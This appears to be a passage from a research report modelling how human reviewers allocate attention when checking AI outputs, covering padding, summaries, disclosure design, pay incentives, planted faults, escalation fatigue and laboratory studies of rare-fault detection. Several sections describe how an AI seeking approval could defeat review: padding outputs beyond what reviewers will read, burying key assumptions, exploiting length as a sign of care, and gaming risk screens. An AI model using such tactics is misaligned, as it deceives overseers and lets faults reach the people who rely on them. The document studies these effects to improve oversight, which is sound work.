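A reviewer who has reason to start reading a long output also has reason to continue until they find the fault or reach the end, rather than stop halfway. After n steps without a fault, the probability that the next step contains it is p/(N − pn), which increases with n, so each step is a little more worth reading than the one before. The exact limit is slightly above 100 steps because a reviewer who finds the fault can stop early. Such a reviewer reads N − p(N − 1)/2 steps on average, and setting k times this number equal to pL gives a limit of 102 steps.

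In this model, if the AI pads a 60-step output to 120 steps and the reviewer can't recognise the padding without reading it, the miss rate goes from zero to 100%. Extra length from extra work is different, because the fault rate rises with the number of steps. A reviewer who reads a 40-step output with a 4% fault rate will also read an 80-step output with an 8% fault rate, since the maximum length they will read doubles too.

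The limit also falls as the AI improves. At a fault rate of 1%, it is about 20 steps. A reviewer who caught every fault in 60-step outputs at a fault rate of 5% would catch none at 1%, so 10 faults per 1,000 outputs would get through.

Real reviewers are unlikely to switch so abruptly. They differ in how much effort reading takes them and how much they mind missing a fault, so a team's average miss rate would rise gradually with length. A reviewer who tires would stop partway through, because each further step would take more effort. A strict deadline would also make the miss rate rise gradually. If reading takes no effort but the reviewer has time for only 100 steps, they read half of a 200-step output and miss half the faults.

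### Listing the assumptions

Suppose an output has 200 steps, and the AI lists ten assumptions that together account for 80% of the fault probability. Without the list, the output is too long to be worth reading, so the reviewer misses every fault. Each listed assumption has a 0.4% chance of being wrong. Reading one avoids an expected loss of 0.04 and takes effort equivalent to 0.005, so the reviewer reads all ten. If they are all sound, the chance of a fault elsewhere is about 1%, spread over 190 steps, so the reviewer approves the output without reading further. The list reduces the miss rate from 100% to 20%, or from 50 missed faults to 10 per 1,000 outputs.

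For a shorter output, the same kind of list makes review worse. Without a list, a reviewer reads all of an 80-step output and misses no faults. With a list of ten assumptions that account for 80% of the fault probability, the reviewer reads those ten, skips the other 70 steps because they are no longer worth the effort, and misses 20% of the faults. The reviewer is better off, because the combined loss from reading effort and missed faults falls from 0.39 to 0.15 per output, but the organisation gets more faulty outputs.

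Summaries can backfire in the same way. Suppose a summary takes as long to read as one step and reveals half of all faults. It halves the miss rate for a 200-step output but raises it from zero to 50% for an 80-step output, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the summary approves the output without reading the rest. If only a deadline limited reviewers, they would use the time saved to read other steps, and neither problem would arise. With time to read 100 steps of a 200-step output, a reviewer who reads the ten assumptions first and then 90 of the remaining 190 steps misses about 11% of faults instead of half.

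Much also depends on whether the list contains the faults. It might omit, for example, a mistaken growth rate that the AI took for granted. If the ten assumptions account for only 10% of the fault probability but the reviewer believes they account for 80%, the reviewer misses 90% of faults and thinks that about 1% of the approved outputs are faulty, when the real figure is 4.5%.

Order matters in the search model only if the reviewer can't skip ahead, for instance because later steps make no sense without earlier ones. If the ten assumptions come first in a 200-step output, the reviewer reads them and stops. If more than about 78 other steps come before them, reaching them takes more effort than it's worth, and the reviewer approves the output without reading any of it.

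### What a well-meaning sender should leave out

The *sender* decides what the reviewer sees. It may be the AI itself, the designer of the review screen or a second model that summarises the first one's work. A sender who wants good decisions may do better to leave some information out, even though the reviewer can ignore what isn't useful.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) show in *Attention Management* that giving the reader all the information is guaranteed to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. In their model, the sender wants the reader to make good decisions but gives no weight to the reader's effort. If the only question is whether an output is sound or faulty, all information helps to answer it, and the sender should provide everything. With several issues, the reader might focus on the wrong ones or learn a little about each, and the sender can sometimes prevent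 this by withholding some information.

A companion paper, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to the square of the error. Learning takes effort equal to κ times the squared distance between the student's earlier and later beliefs, but the teacher cares only about the marks.

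The figures below are this report's own calculations from the model, assuming that κ is 0.6 and the three answers are equally common. If the teacher explains everything, the student learns just enough to rule out either true or false for each question, answers ⅔ or −⅔, and loses 0.22 marks on average. If the teacher presents one in ten of the true and false questions as uncertain, the student learns everything presented, gets only the mislabelled questions wrong, and loses 0.07 marks on average.

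This works because the "uncertain" group now contains some true cases and some false ones. The student doesn't have to change their beliefs as much to tell that group from the others, so learning takes less effort. The best answer for the group is still 0, so identifying it is just as useful.

Some faults are trivial and others serious, so reviewers often have to distinguish more than two states, even when they can give only two verdicts. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, give examples with two actions and three or more states in which full disclosure isn't the best policy. They also show that a well-meaning sender should disclose everything if the reader has a fixed capacity for information, since the reader then can't save effort by paying less attention overall.

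The single-issue theorem assumes that readers can acquire information in any form, so it doesn't cover the search model. In that model, an organisation that cares only about misses would rather withhold the list for an 80-step output, even though the only question is whether the output is sound. Courts also withhold information when they exclude evidence. Lipnowski and colleagues mention work by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge decides which evidence a jury may consider and the jurors choose which of it to examine, at a cost. In some of the examples in that work, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

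*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) analyzes what a well-meaning sender should disclose to a reader who must choose between two actions and for whom taking in the message requires effort, measured in Shannon information. The sender should give full details of cases in which the choice matters little, but group medium-stakes cases with high-stakes ones. A review tool designed this way would give full details of borderline outputs and use the same warning for serious and disastrous faults. The reviewer would then read warnings about serious faults more carefully, because any warning might concern a disastrous one.

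This advice is hard to follow. The sender has to know how serious a fault is, and an AI that detected an error in its growth rate could simply correct it. A second model that estimates where faults are likely to be is a better candidate. The sender must also commit to a disclosure rule in advance. Bloedel and Segal find that without this commitment, even a well-meaning sender is tempted to exaggerate. If a checking tool labels every problem "critical" to get the reviewer's attention, the label soon becomes useless. In Bloedel and Segal's 2019 presentation, a well-meaning sender who hasn't committed to a rule can credibly convey at most which action is better.

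### A sender with other aims

A sender may instead want the reader to reach a particular verdict. The standard example is an online shop that wants to sell a product, and an AI system that learned in training to win approval could be in the same position. Bloedel and Segal find that when the sender and the reader want different things, the sender may provide detailed information about exactly the cases where they disagree about what to do. The detail distracts readers and leads them to make mistakes.

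*Attention Manipulation* (2017) finds that sellers who may only make true statements can still effectively hide information that would put buyers off. The water report similarly discloses its growth rate but puts it on page 23 of 40. Requiring AI systems to disclose all their assumptions wouldn't help much if the systems could choose where to put them.

Both kinds of sender sometimes provide more information to attract the reader's attention, so the reader can't infer the sender's aims from the amount of detail alone. In human review, a sender who wants approval has little reason to attract attention if the reviewer would approve the output unread. If the reviewer would reject it unread, the sender has to give the reviewer a reason to read it.

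Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that, under some attention costs, the sender benefits from simplifying or complicating the language of a message without changing its content. Under Shannon's cost the sender doesn't benefit, for the same reason that padding has no effect.

### Length as a sign of care

Reviewers may also take length as a sign that the author was careful, because people usually have to work harder to write a long report. Length can then matter even with Shannon's cost, because it changes the reviewer's belief about the fault rate.

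Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty, and the reviewer believes that 60% of sound outputs are long but only 20% of faulty ones are. The reviewer therefore believes that 1.7% of long outputs are faulty, which is below the inattention threshold of 1.9% in the earlier example, and approves every long output unread. If the AI in fact makes all its outputs long, 50 faults per 1,000 outputs get through, compared with 17 if the reviewer had known that length was unrelated to faults. In the search model, the same belief lowers the maximum length that the reviewer will read from about 100 steps to about 34.

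The belief that longer work is more careful may have been reasonable for human authors, but length is weak evidence of how careful an AI was. Reviewers who seldom hear about the errors they missed may keep that belief.

Reviewers may miss more faults in long outputs because they take length as a sign of care, or because long outputs take more effort to search. An experiment that varies only length can't distinguish these explanations. One solution is to tell reviewers that the experimenters chose the length at random. The effect should then disappear if length matters only as a sign of care, but remain if the cause is the effort of reading.

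### Predictions by cost function

The table compares the three kinds of attention cost for reviewers who know the fault rate and don't treat length or layout as evidence of quality. Under the search cost, reviewers incur a cost for each step they read and have no deadline.

| Change to the output | Shannon's cost | Neighbourhood-based cost | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | No effect | More misses if it makes sound and faulty outputs harder to tell apart | More misses once the output is too long to be worth reading |
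| Adding a summary | No effect | Fewer misses if it makes faults stand out | Fewer misses in long outputs if it reveals faults, but possibly more in outputs the reviewer would have read in full |
| Putting likely faults first | No effect | Fewer misses if it brings together figures that need comparing | Fewer misses in long outputs if the reviewer can't skip ahead |
| Flagging assumptions | No effect | Fewer misses if the flag makes a wrong assumption look different from a right one | Far fewer misses in long outputs if most faults are in the flagged steps, but possibly more in outputs the reviewer would have read in full |

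## Models of people checking a machine that is usually right

In the models so far, the reviewer works alone. But many reviewers get help from a machine, such as a program that reruns a report's calculations or a second AI model that labels the first one's work as sound or faulty. If that help is usually right, it changes how much checking seems worthwhile to them.

### A free but partial check

Boyacı and colleagues model a person who must decide whether something is good, which requires two conditions to hold. A machine assesses the first condition accurately, with no effort from the person. The person must find out the rest, at the attention cost λ from the basic model. For the water report, a program could check the arithmetic, but the engineer would still have to judge the assumptions. If the program finds an arithmetic error, the engineer can reject the report without reading it. If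 it finds none, the report is more likely to be sound but may still contain a bad growth rate.

When the two kinds of error are equally serious, this help never lowers the share of correct verdicts. Suppose a reviewer who pays attention is right 80% of the time. As noted earlier, that share is the same at every fault rate between the two thresholds. Every verdict on an output the machine rules out is correct. On the others, the reviewer either pays attention and is again right 80% of the time, or stops looking because giving them all the same verdict would be right at least that often.

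The number of misses can rise even when overall accuracy improves. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the machine rules out 200 of them, so that half of the remaining 800 are sound. The share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to 84%, and false rejections fall from 133 to 80. But misses rise from 67 to 80, because the reviewer is now more willing to approve the outputs the machine lets through.

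Boyacı and colleagues find that misses rise under a wider range of conditions when recognising a faulty output matters more than recognising a sound one, as it usually does in AI review. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer loses 10 for a miss and 1 for a false rejection, and at a fault rate of 10%, 12 faults per 1,000 outputs get through. If the reviewer is given a free tool that catches half the faults and never flags a sound output, the model predicts that 16 get through. Only 6 would if the reviewer still missed 12% of the faults they saw. The number rises because, while the reviewer is paying attention, 1.9% of approved outputs are faulty whatever the fault rate, and the tool leads the reviewer to approve 804 outputs instead of 628. The tool would have to catch about 88% of faults before fewer got through than without it. The reviewer is still better off with the tool, because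 false rejections fall from 284 to 111.

Help can also increase effort. Suppose an AI system files bug reports, four in five of them wrong, and a reviewer decides which ones engineers should see. A free automatic test rules out three in five of all the reports, and half of the rest are real. An unhurried reviewer processes 0.25 bits per report without the test and 0.21 bits with it. A reviewer under time pressure, who finds each bit twice as burdensome to process, rejects every report unread without the test. The test leaves reports that are uncertain enough to be worth reading, so this reviewer's effort rises from zero to 0.08 bits per report, and the share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to 90%. Boyacı and colleagues prove more generally that help raises effort only when the person is already short of attention, for instance because of multitasking.

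These results depend on the person knowing how reliable the machine's report is. In an extension where the person partly mistrusts the machine, using it still never lowers overall accuracy, but it can increase false rejections instead of misses. Too much trust is more dangerous, because a reviewer who underestimates the fault rate may stop looking. In the worked example, the reviewer stops looking if they believe the tool catches 85% of faults when it catches only half.

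### What explanations do

Explanations might protect people from misplaced trust in a machine. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, model a machine that is sometimes perfectly accurate and otherwise guesses at random. The person can't see which is happening, but the machine's explanation gives a clue. The clue can range from worthless to always revealing whether the machine is guessing.

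The table shows an invented case in which half of all outputs are sound, the machine can determine the answer 40% of the time, and a reviewer who pays attention is right 80% of the time. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct machine verdict.

| How often the clue is correct | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct verdicts | Information processed, bits per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 17% | 3% | 80% | 0.16 |
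| 69% | 17% | 3% | 80% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 13% | 4% | 83% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 6% | 6% | 88% | 0.17 |

Weak explanations save the reviewer effort but don't improve the verdicts, because the reviewer learns a little from the clue and checks less to match. Above about 69% in this example, a reassuring explanation convinces the reviewer to accept the machine's verdict without further thought, and accuracy starts to improve. Overreliance falls because the reviewer now knows when to be suspicious. But a suspicious reviewer works out the answer alone and sometimes contradicts a correct guess by the machine, so underreliance rises.

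Reviewers spend slightly more effort here with perfect explanations than with none, because perfect explanations expose every guess and the reviewer then has to start from scratch. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, this can happen when explanations are most needed, which is when a person who doubts the machine has little time for a complex task.

In the model, reading an explanation takes no effort. That is hard to accept for language models, whose explanations may be longer than their answers. In the model, an explanation is also relevant only to whether the reviewer should trust the machine. Real explanations often contain evidence about the answer itself, which would help the reviewer more, or a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, which could do harm if the reviewer doesn't know how often such arguments mislead.

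### The contracting paradox

In these models, the reviewer wants to avoid errors for unspecified reasons. Employers often have to create that motivation through pay. In 2025, Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described what they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*, in which paying people to check an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose checking an output takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and always catches a fault. The employer pays R dollars for each output that turns out to be correct, and the AI's error rate is p. A reviewer who skips the check earns R(1 − p) on average, and one who checks earns R − 1 after allowing for the effort. Checking is worthwhile only if

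R ≥ 1/p

The employer must therefore pay $10 per output at an error rate of 10%, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. At 1%, the employer pays $10,000 for each fault caught, although finding it takes only $100 of effort. Nearly all of that money is paid for outputs that would have been correct without the check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that pay must grow in proportion to 1/p under any rule that is linear in the number of correct outputs. Random spot checks don't avoid this growth, because they find the AI's errors no more often than the errors occur. Yin, Su and Li also derive a weaker bound for any pay rule based on accuracy, which is that a risk-neutral reviewer's pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p).

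Paying for larger batches seems to weaken the paradox, though. At an error rate of 0.1%, an employer could offer a bonus of just over $10,000 for 10,000 flawless outputs, or about $1 each. A reviewer who skipped the checks would leave about ten faults and almost certainly lose the bonus, so checking everything would be worthwhile. But a reviewer who missed a single fault would also lose the whole bonus, and the employer would have to discover every fault.

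The paradox depends mostly on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the employer could pay $1 per output and fine the reviewer a little over $100 for each miss, checking would cost the employer only that $1 when the error rate is 1%. Few employers can impose fines that large, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence has a similar effect. The paradox should therefore be most severe for casual workers with little to lose, such as people who label data online.

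The magazine Knowledge at Wharton lists what a rational manager might do about the paradox: delay using the better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It suggests looking for AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a related effect in investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay the worker more to make effort worthwhile.

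Checking can also create work for the checker. In a model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task by hand. The benefit of checking is proportional to

(AI's error rate) × (value of a correct result from redoing the task − effort of redoing it)

When AI accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, the error rate falls from 35% to 5%, so a worker must be seven times as good at finding errors for even a little checking to be worthwhile. Some workers rationally stop checking, and the institution can end up worse off than it was without AI, even though nobody is biased. Two workers with almost the same skill can also do very different amounts of checking. This follows from the assumption that a worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed to the AI, which makes it best to hand over all of them or none.

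### Paying for planted faults

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant faults in a random share of outputs, called *sentinels*, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. Suppose 5% of outputs are sentinels and the bonus is $20. A reviewer who can't tell which ones they are gains an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1 by checking an output, which just covers the effort. The employer pays an average of $1 per output in bonuses whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%, plus the expense of preparing the sentinels.

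In their model, the reviewer chooses effort e so that

ρ × (value of the bonus) × q′(e) = c′(e)

where ρ is the share of sentinels, q(e) is the chance of catching a fault and c(e) is the cost of effort. The left side is the gain from a little more effort and the right side is its cost. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation.

Planting faults also works in the rational inattention model, provided that the bonus makes the reviewer mind missing a planted fault as much as a real one. With the costs in the worked example and a real fault rate of 1%, the reviewer approves everything and 10 faults per 1,000 outputs get through. If planted faults raise the total rate to 5%, the reviewer misses only a third of all faults, so 3 or 4 of the 10 real ones get through. But the reviewer also starts rejecting about 11% of sound outputs, which an employer who cares about delays may not want.

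The remedy works only if planted faults look like natural ones. Altering the AI's output is an easy way to plant faults in bulk, but the errors may look unnatural. Reusing mistakes that people have already corrected is more convincing, but it can't cover a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet. If every sentinel contains an arithmetic slip, a reviewer has no extra reason to question a growth rate. The employer also has to know the right answer for each sentinel and remove any planted fault the reviewer misses before somebody acts on the output.

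The model also assumes that all reviewers are alike and that the employer knows how effort translates into accuracy. In simulations with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues combined sentinels with a method for choosing which items people should label, and reached the same statistical precision for roughly 70% to 80% less money. The simulated labellers' effort followed an assumed formula, so the savings are weak evidence of how real people would respond to the bonus.

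### Many outputs and few checks

Better pay can't help a reviewer who has no time left. *Flow-by-Flow* defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions times the time each one needs. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year while the organisation adds the same number of reviewers each year, the load must eventually exceed capacity. If capacity is otherwise fixed and the load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps much more. The result depends entirely on the assumed growth rates, and it fails if AI tools increase reviewers' capacity as fast as they increase the load.

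Once reviewers can't check everything, they have to choose what to check. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models this choice in two stages. A cheap *screen*, such as an automatic risk score, covers K items, and people then verify at most B of them. Only a share p of the items would yield useful information if somebody verified them. For a reviewer looking for faults, these can stand for the faulty outputs. The quality of the screen, J, is the mutual information between an item's score and whether it is one of the useful ones. *Epistemic throughput* is the greatest reduction in uncertainty that the whole process can achieve, and it satisfies

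information gained ≤ B × I × (p + √(½ ln 2 × J × K/B))

where I is the information gained by verifying one useful item. The expression in parentheses limits the *hit rate*, the share of verified items that turn out to be useful. Without a screen the hit rate is just p, because people can only pick items at random. A screen can raise it, and the possible improvement grows with the square root of both the screen's quality and the number of items per check.

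For example, suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs are faulty and a reviewer can check 20. Random checks would find 0.4 faults on average. With a very weak screen that provides 0.001 bits of information per output, less than 1% of what is needed to identify the faulty ones, the reviewer could find at most about three faults on average, a hit rate of 15%.

Many screens fall short of the bound. Checking the items with the highest scores gives the same square-root growth when the screen is weak and people check a fixed share of the items. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the hit rate in this example is 3% or 4%, so the 20 checks find less than one fault on average. Screening more items helps only slightly, because the best of 2,000 bell-curve scores is not much higher than the best of 1,000. Screening many items is far more useful when a few score well above all the others. Lei You suggests that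 if doubling the number of screened items barely improves the best few candidates, more screening is probably not worth it.

This model leaves out psychology. People in it can do exactly B checks, never tire, and learn a useful item's true type whenever they verify it. The number of checks does not depend on how the items look or how serious errors would be. The result depends on the shape of the score distribution, which could change if AI systems learned to produce outputs that score well on the screen. Like any measure in bits, the measure of success does not account for stakes.

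### When sending more to the reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer's accuracy may depend on how many actions the automated screen passes on to them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this for permission prompts from AI agents. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each of 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead automatically, and the guard *escalated* the rest to a human reviewer.

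The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches 20% after 65 reviews. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
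|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the best escalation rate. Routine requests use up the reviewer's early, reliable checks, so the reviewer is already tired when later dangerous actions arrive.

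Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people, and says that the result follows from it. Records from deployed agents can show whether real reviewers get worse over a session in this way. The labels are also one author's judgments. When three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately, and their majority verdict matched the author's label 74% of the time. The actions were mostly hard or ambiguous cases, and the guard performed poorly on them. To avoid letting any dangerous action through automatically, it had to escalate nearly every safe one too. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for a working system.

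The order of review matters as much as fatigue. If the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones to the end of the queue would never make the reviewer miss more of the dangerous ones, so escalating everything would be the safest policy. A reviewer can't sort actions by risk when an agent stops and waits for approval at each step, but could sort a day's worth of finished reports that way.

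A rational reviewer who never tires can produce the same pattern, because safe requests dilute the dangerous ones. Suppose the guard escalates 100 actions, ten of which are dangerous. With the costs in the worked example, the reviewer misses about one of the ten. If the guard also escalates 200 safe actions that the reviewer can't tell apart from the others without checking, the share of dangerous actions falls to 3.3%, and the reviewer misses about five. A rest break wouldn't reduce these misses, although it would restore the accuracy of Turan's reviewer.

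## Laboratory tests of how people allocate attention

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the fault rate and the cost of a mistake, which nobody in an office knows exactly. Economists often ask people to look at a field of coloured dots and judge which of two colours is more common, and pay them for being right. By changing the payment and the odds over many repetitions, they can measure how often people make each kind of mistake.

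### Counting red and blue balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran four experiments on how students allocate attention. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls in random positions. In the simplest version, either 49 or 51 of them were red, with equal probability, and participants knew this. They could look for as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. A few people did count. The others made errors because they didn't think the answer was worth the effort of counting.

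An experiment with 28 people tested whether people adjust how much attention they pay or simply make the best of information of fixed quality. In one version of the task, participants chose between a safe option and option B, which paid slightly more than the safe option if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Finding out the number was hardly worth the effort, and when there were 51 red balls, people chose B only 28% of the time. The other version added a third option that paid a lot if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made the number worth finding out, and people who discovered that there were 51 red balls chose B, so its share in that case rose to 56%. If the quality of their information had been fixed, adding an option could not have made people choose B more often.

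Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 percentage points of probability of winning $40. Only one of the 200 questions counted, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. The average accuracy of the 52 participants rose from 67% to 75%. This contradicts the fixed-capacity version of the model, which predicts equal accuracy at every reward. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of the two general conditions for rational inattention in 81% of participants, but those conditions are easy to meet when there are only two states and two actions.

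But people responded much less to the reward than Shannon's cost predicts. In this task, the model makes the odds of a correct answer equal to e^(reward/λ). Accuracy was 67% when the reward was 5 points, which implies a λ of about 7. With that λ, a person should make about one mistake in 700,000 answers when the reward is 95 points. Actual accuracy at 95 points was 75%, which implies a λ of about 86. The weak response also appears within individuals, so it does not come only from averaging careful counters with people who always guess, a mix that would also barely respond to pay. In 221 comparisons of the same person at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly less than the model predicts in 66 cases and significantly more in 8.

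The Shannon cost function also failed to predict how similarity between states affects accuracy in an experiment with 23 people. Participants earned $10 for correctly saying which side of the midpoint the number of red balls was on, and that number could take up to 20 values around 50. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50, whereas the Shannon model predicts equal accuracy at 51 and 60 because the payoffs are the same. In the version published in 2023, Dean and Neligh report that the best-fitting model makes some states harder to tell apart than others and allows for more flexible responses to incentives. That model is closer to the neighbourhood-based cost function than to Shannon's.

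### Making one answer rarer

The remaining experiment, with 54 people, most closely resembles the work of a reviewer whose AI is improving. Each screen showed either 47 or 53 red balls, a correct answer was worth $10, and the probability of 47 rose in steps from 50% to 85%. In the average results below, a screen with 47 red balls counts as sound, and answering 47 counts as approval.

| Fault rate | Miss rate | False rejections | Faulty share of approvals |
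|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 23% | 27% |
| 40% | 38% | 12% | 22% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 51% | 9% | 9% |

Participants missed a larger share of faults when faults were rarer, as the model predicts. But the share of approved items that were faulty fell by two thirds, whereas the model predicts that it stays constant for anyone still paying attention. Some of that fall is consistent with the model, which predicts a falling share among people who have stopped looking.

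Fewer people stopped looking than predicted. Dean and Neligh used each person's answers at even odds to estimate the fault rate at which that person should stop. At a fault rate of 15%, 38 of the 54 people should have approved everything, which would have made the average miss rate at least 70%. The actual average was 51%. Of the people who should have stopped at a given rate, only about 30% approved every screen. Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of a person's threshold, so some of those who kept looking may have been misclassified.

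The constancy prediction was more accurate among people who were clearly expected to keep looking. Their confidence in each answer differed significantly from its level at even odds in only one of six comparisons. But some of these groups had as few as eight people, so the comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

### Overrating one's own first guess

Participants in the ball experiments knew the odds. Outside the laboratory people rely on their own beliefs, and they tend to be too sure of them. Psychologists call this *overprecision*. In Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, it makes new information look less valuable than it is. Their model gives the weight that a person puts on new information as

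weight = V/(V + S) − λ/(2φV)

where V is the variance the person believes their own first estimate to have, S is the variance of the noise in the new information, and φ is how much the person cares about accuracy. If the formula gives a negative number, the weight is zero. Take V = S = 4, φ = 2 and λ = 1. A well-calibrated person gives the new information a weight of 0.44. Someone who believes that V is 2 gives it 0.21. Raising the stakes only partly helps, because even with a very large φ the weights are 0.50 and 0.33.

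The three economists tested the model on 1,200 people in Germany. Participants estimated the average age of the people in a group photograph and how far off they expected to be. For a 1927 photograph of physicists, they expected to be about 5 years off but were 11 years off. After five photographs, a randomly chosen two thirds of participants learned whether their errors had mostly been larger or smaller than they expected. Everyone then judged five more photographs, and could revise each estimate after seeing the ages of fifteen people in the picture. The 2 × 2 design also varied how these ages were shown. Some participants saw only the fifteen ages, while others saw them scattered among 85 irrelevant words such as "table".

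Without feedback or irrelevant words, people moved their estimates about 60% of the way to the average of the ages they saw. Telling overconfident people about their overconfidence raised that share by 6.5 percentage points, but the evidence is weak because the effect is significant only in the planned one-sided test. The irrelevant words lowered the share by 14 points, and final estimates were half a year less accurate on average.

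Bosch-Rosa and colleagues treat the extra words as an increase in λ, but adding them is also a small test of padding. Shannon's cost with λ held fixed implies that padding has no effect, but people updated less when the displays were padded, even though they spent slightly longer on them.

The model also predicts that padding harms overconfident people more. The planned analysis found no sign of this. An unplanned analysis did, but it compared people who differed in overconfidence after the feedback, and they may have differed in other ways too. The experiment also didn't vary the payment, so it didn't test whether overconfident people respond less to higher stakes.

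### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have studied rare faults for longer than economists, mostly with pictures. In *vigilance* experiments, people watch or listen for an occasional odd signal, and they miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. Each signal soon disappears, so a moment's distraction can make them miss it. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A report also stays available to its reviewer, so visual search experiments are a better comparison for report review than vigilance experiments.

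In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

The effect also seems to occur among experts at their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The cases were spread over nine months, so that only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. False alarms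 were more common in that session (27% against 20%), but the difference could be chance.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. If anything, that should have made them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain why they found more cancers. Poor image quality doesn't explain it either, because all six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

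### How far the pattern fits the model

In these studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the increase is far smaller than the model predicts. People in the 2005 experiment missed 35 targets per 1,000 images when half the images contained one, and 3 per 1,000 when 1% did. In the first case, at least 6.5% of the images they passed contained a target. If they were willing to accept that much risk, they should have stopped looking when only 1% of images contained a target and missed them all, but they still found 70%.

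Radiologists have professional reasons to keep looking, and a missed cancer matters more in a clinic than in a laboratory, but neither point applies to volunteers looking at pictures of luggage. The volunteers may have felt obliged to do the task they had agreed to do, or some targets may be so obvious that people find them without effort. An office reviewer could feel the same obligation, but it might fade after months of reading sound reports.

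People may come closer to giving up when targets are still rarer. In a game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection here depended on how rare each kind of item was. A reviewer who often finds arithmetic slips could therefore still be poor at noticing a bad growth rate that appears only once a year.

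### A shifted criterion or an early end to the search

Someone who misses more rare targets may be demanding stronger evidence before reporting one, or may be giving up the search sooner. *Signal detection theory* helps separate the two by splitting performance into *sensitivity*, how well a person tells targets from other things, and the *criterion*, how much evidence they need before reporting a target. A higher criterion leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, while stopping early leads to more misses without a matching drop in false alarms, which shows up as lower sensitivity.

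*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell whether a target was present) did not change reliably. The shift is probably exaggerated, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

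A shifted criterion with constant sensitivity is consistent with rational inattention, because Shannon's version predicts this pattern. Under the logit rule, the odds of approving a sound output are e^((L + c)/λ) times the odds of approving a faulty one, whatever the fault rate. This multiple, which is 15.6 in the earlier worked example, measures sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells the two apart. As long as the reviewer pays attention, a change in the fault rate therefore moves the criterion but leaves sensitivity constant. In Dean and Neligh's experiment with changing odds, the averages give multiples between 8 and 14, with no steady trend.

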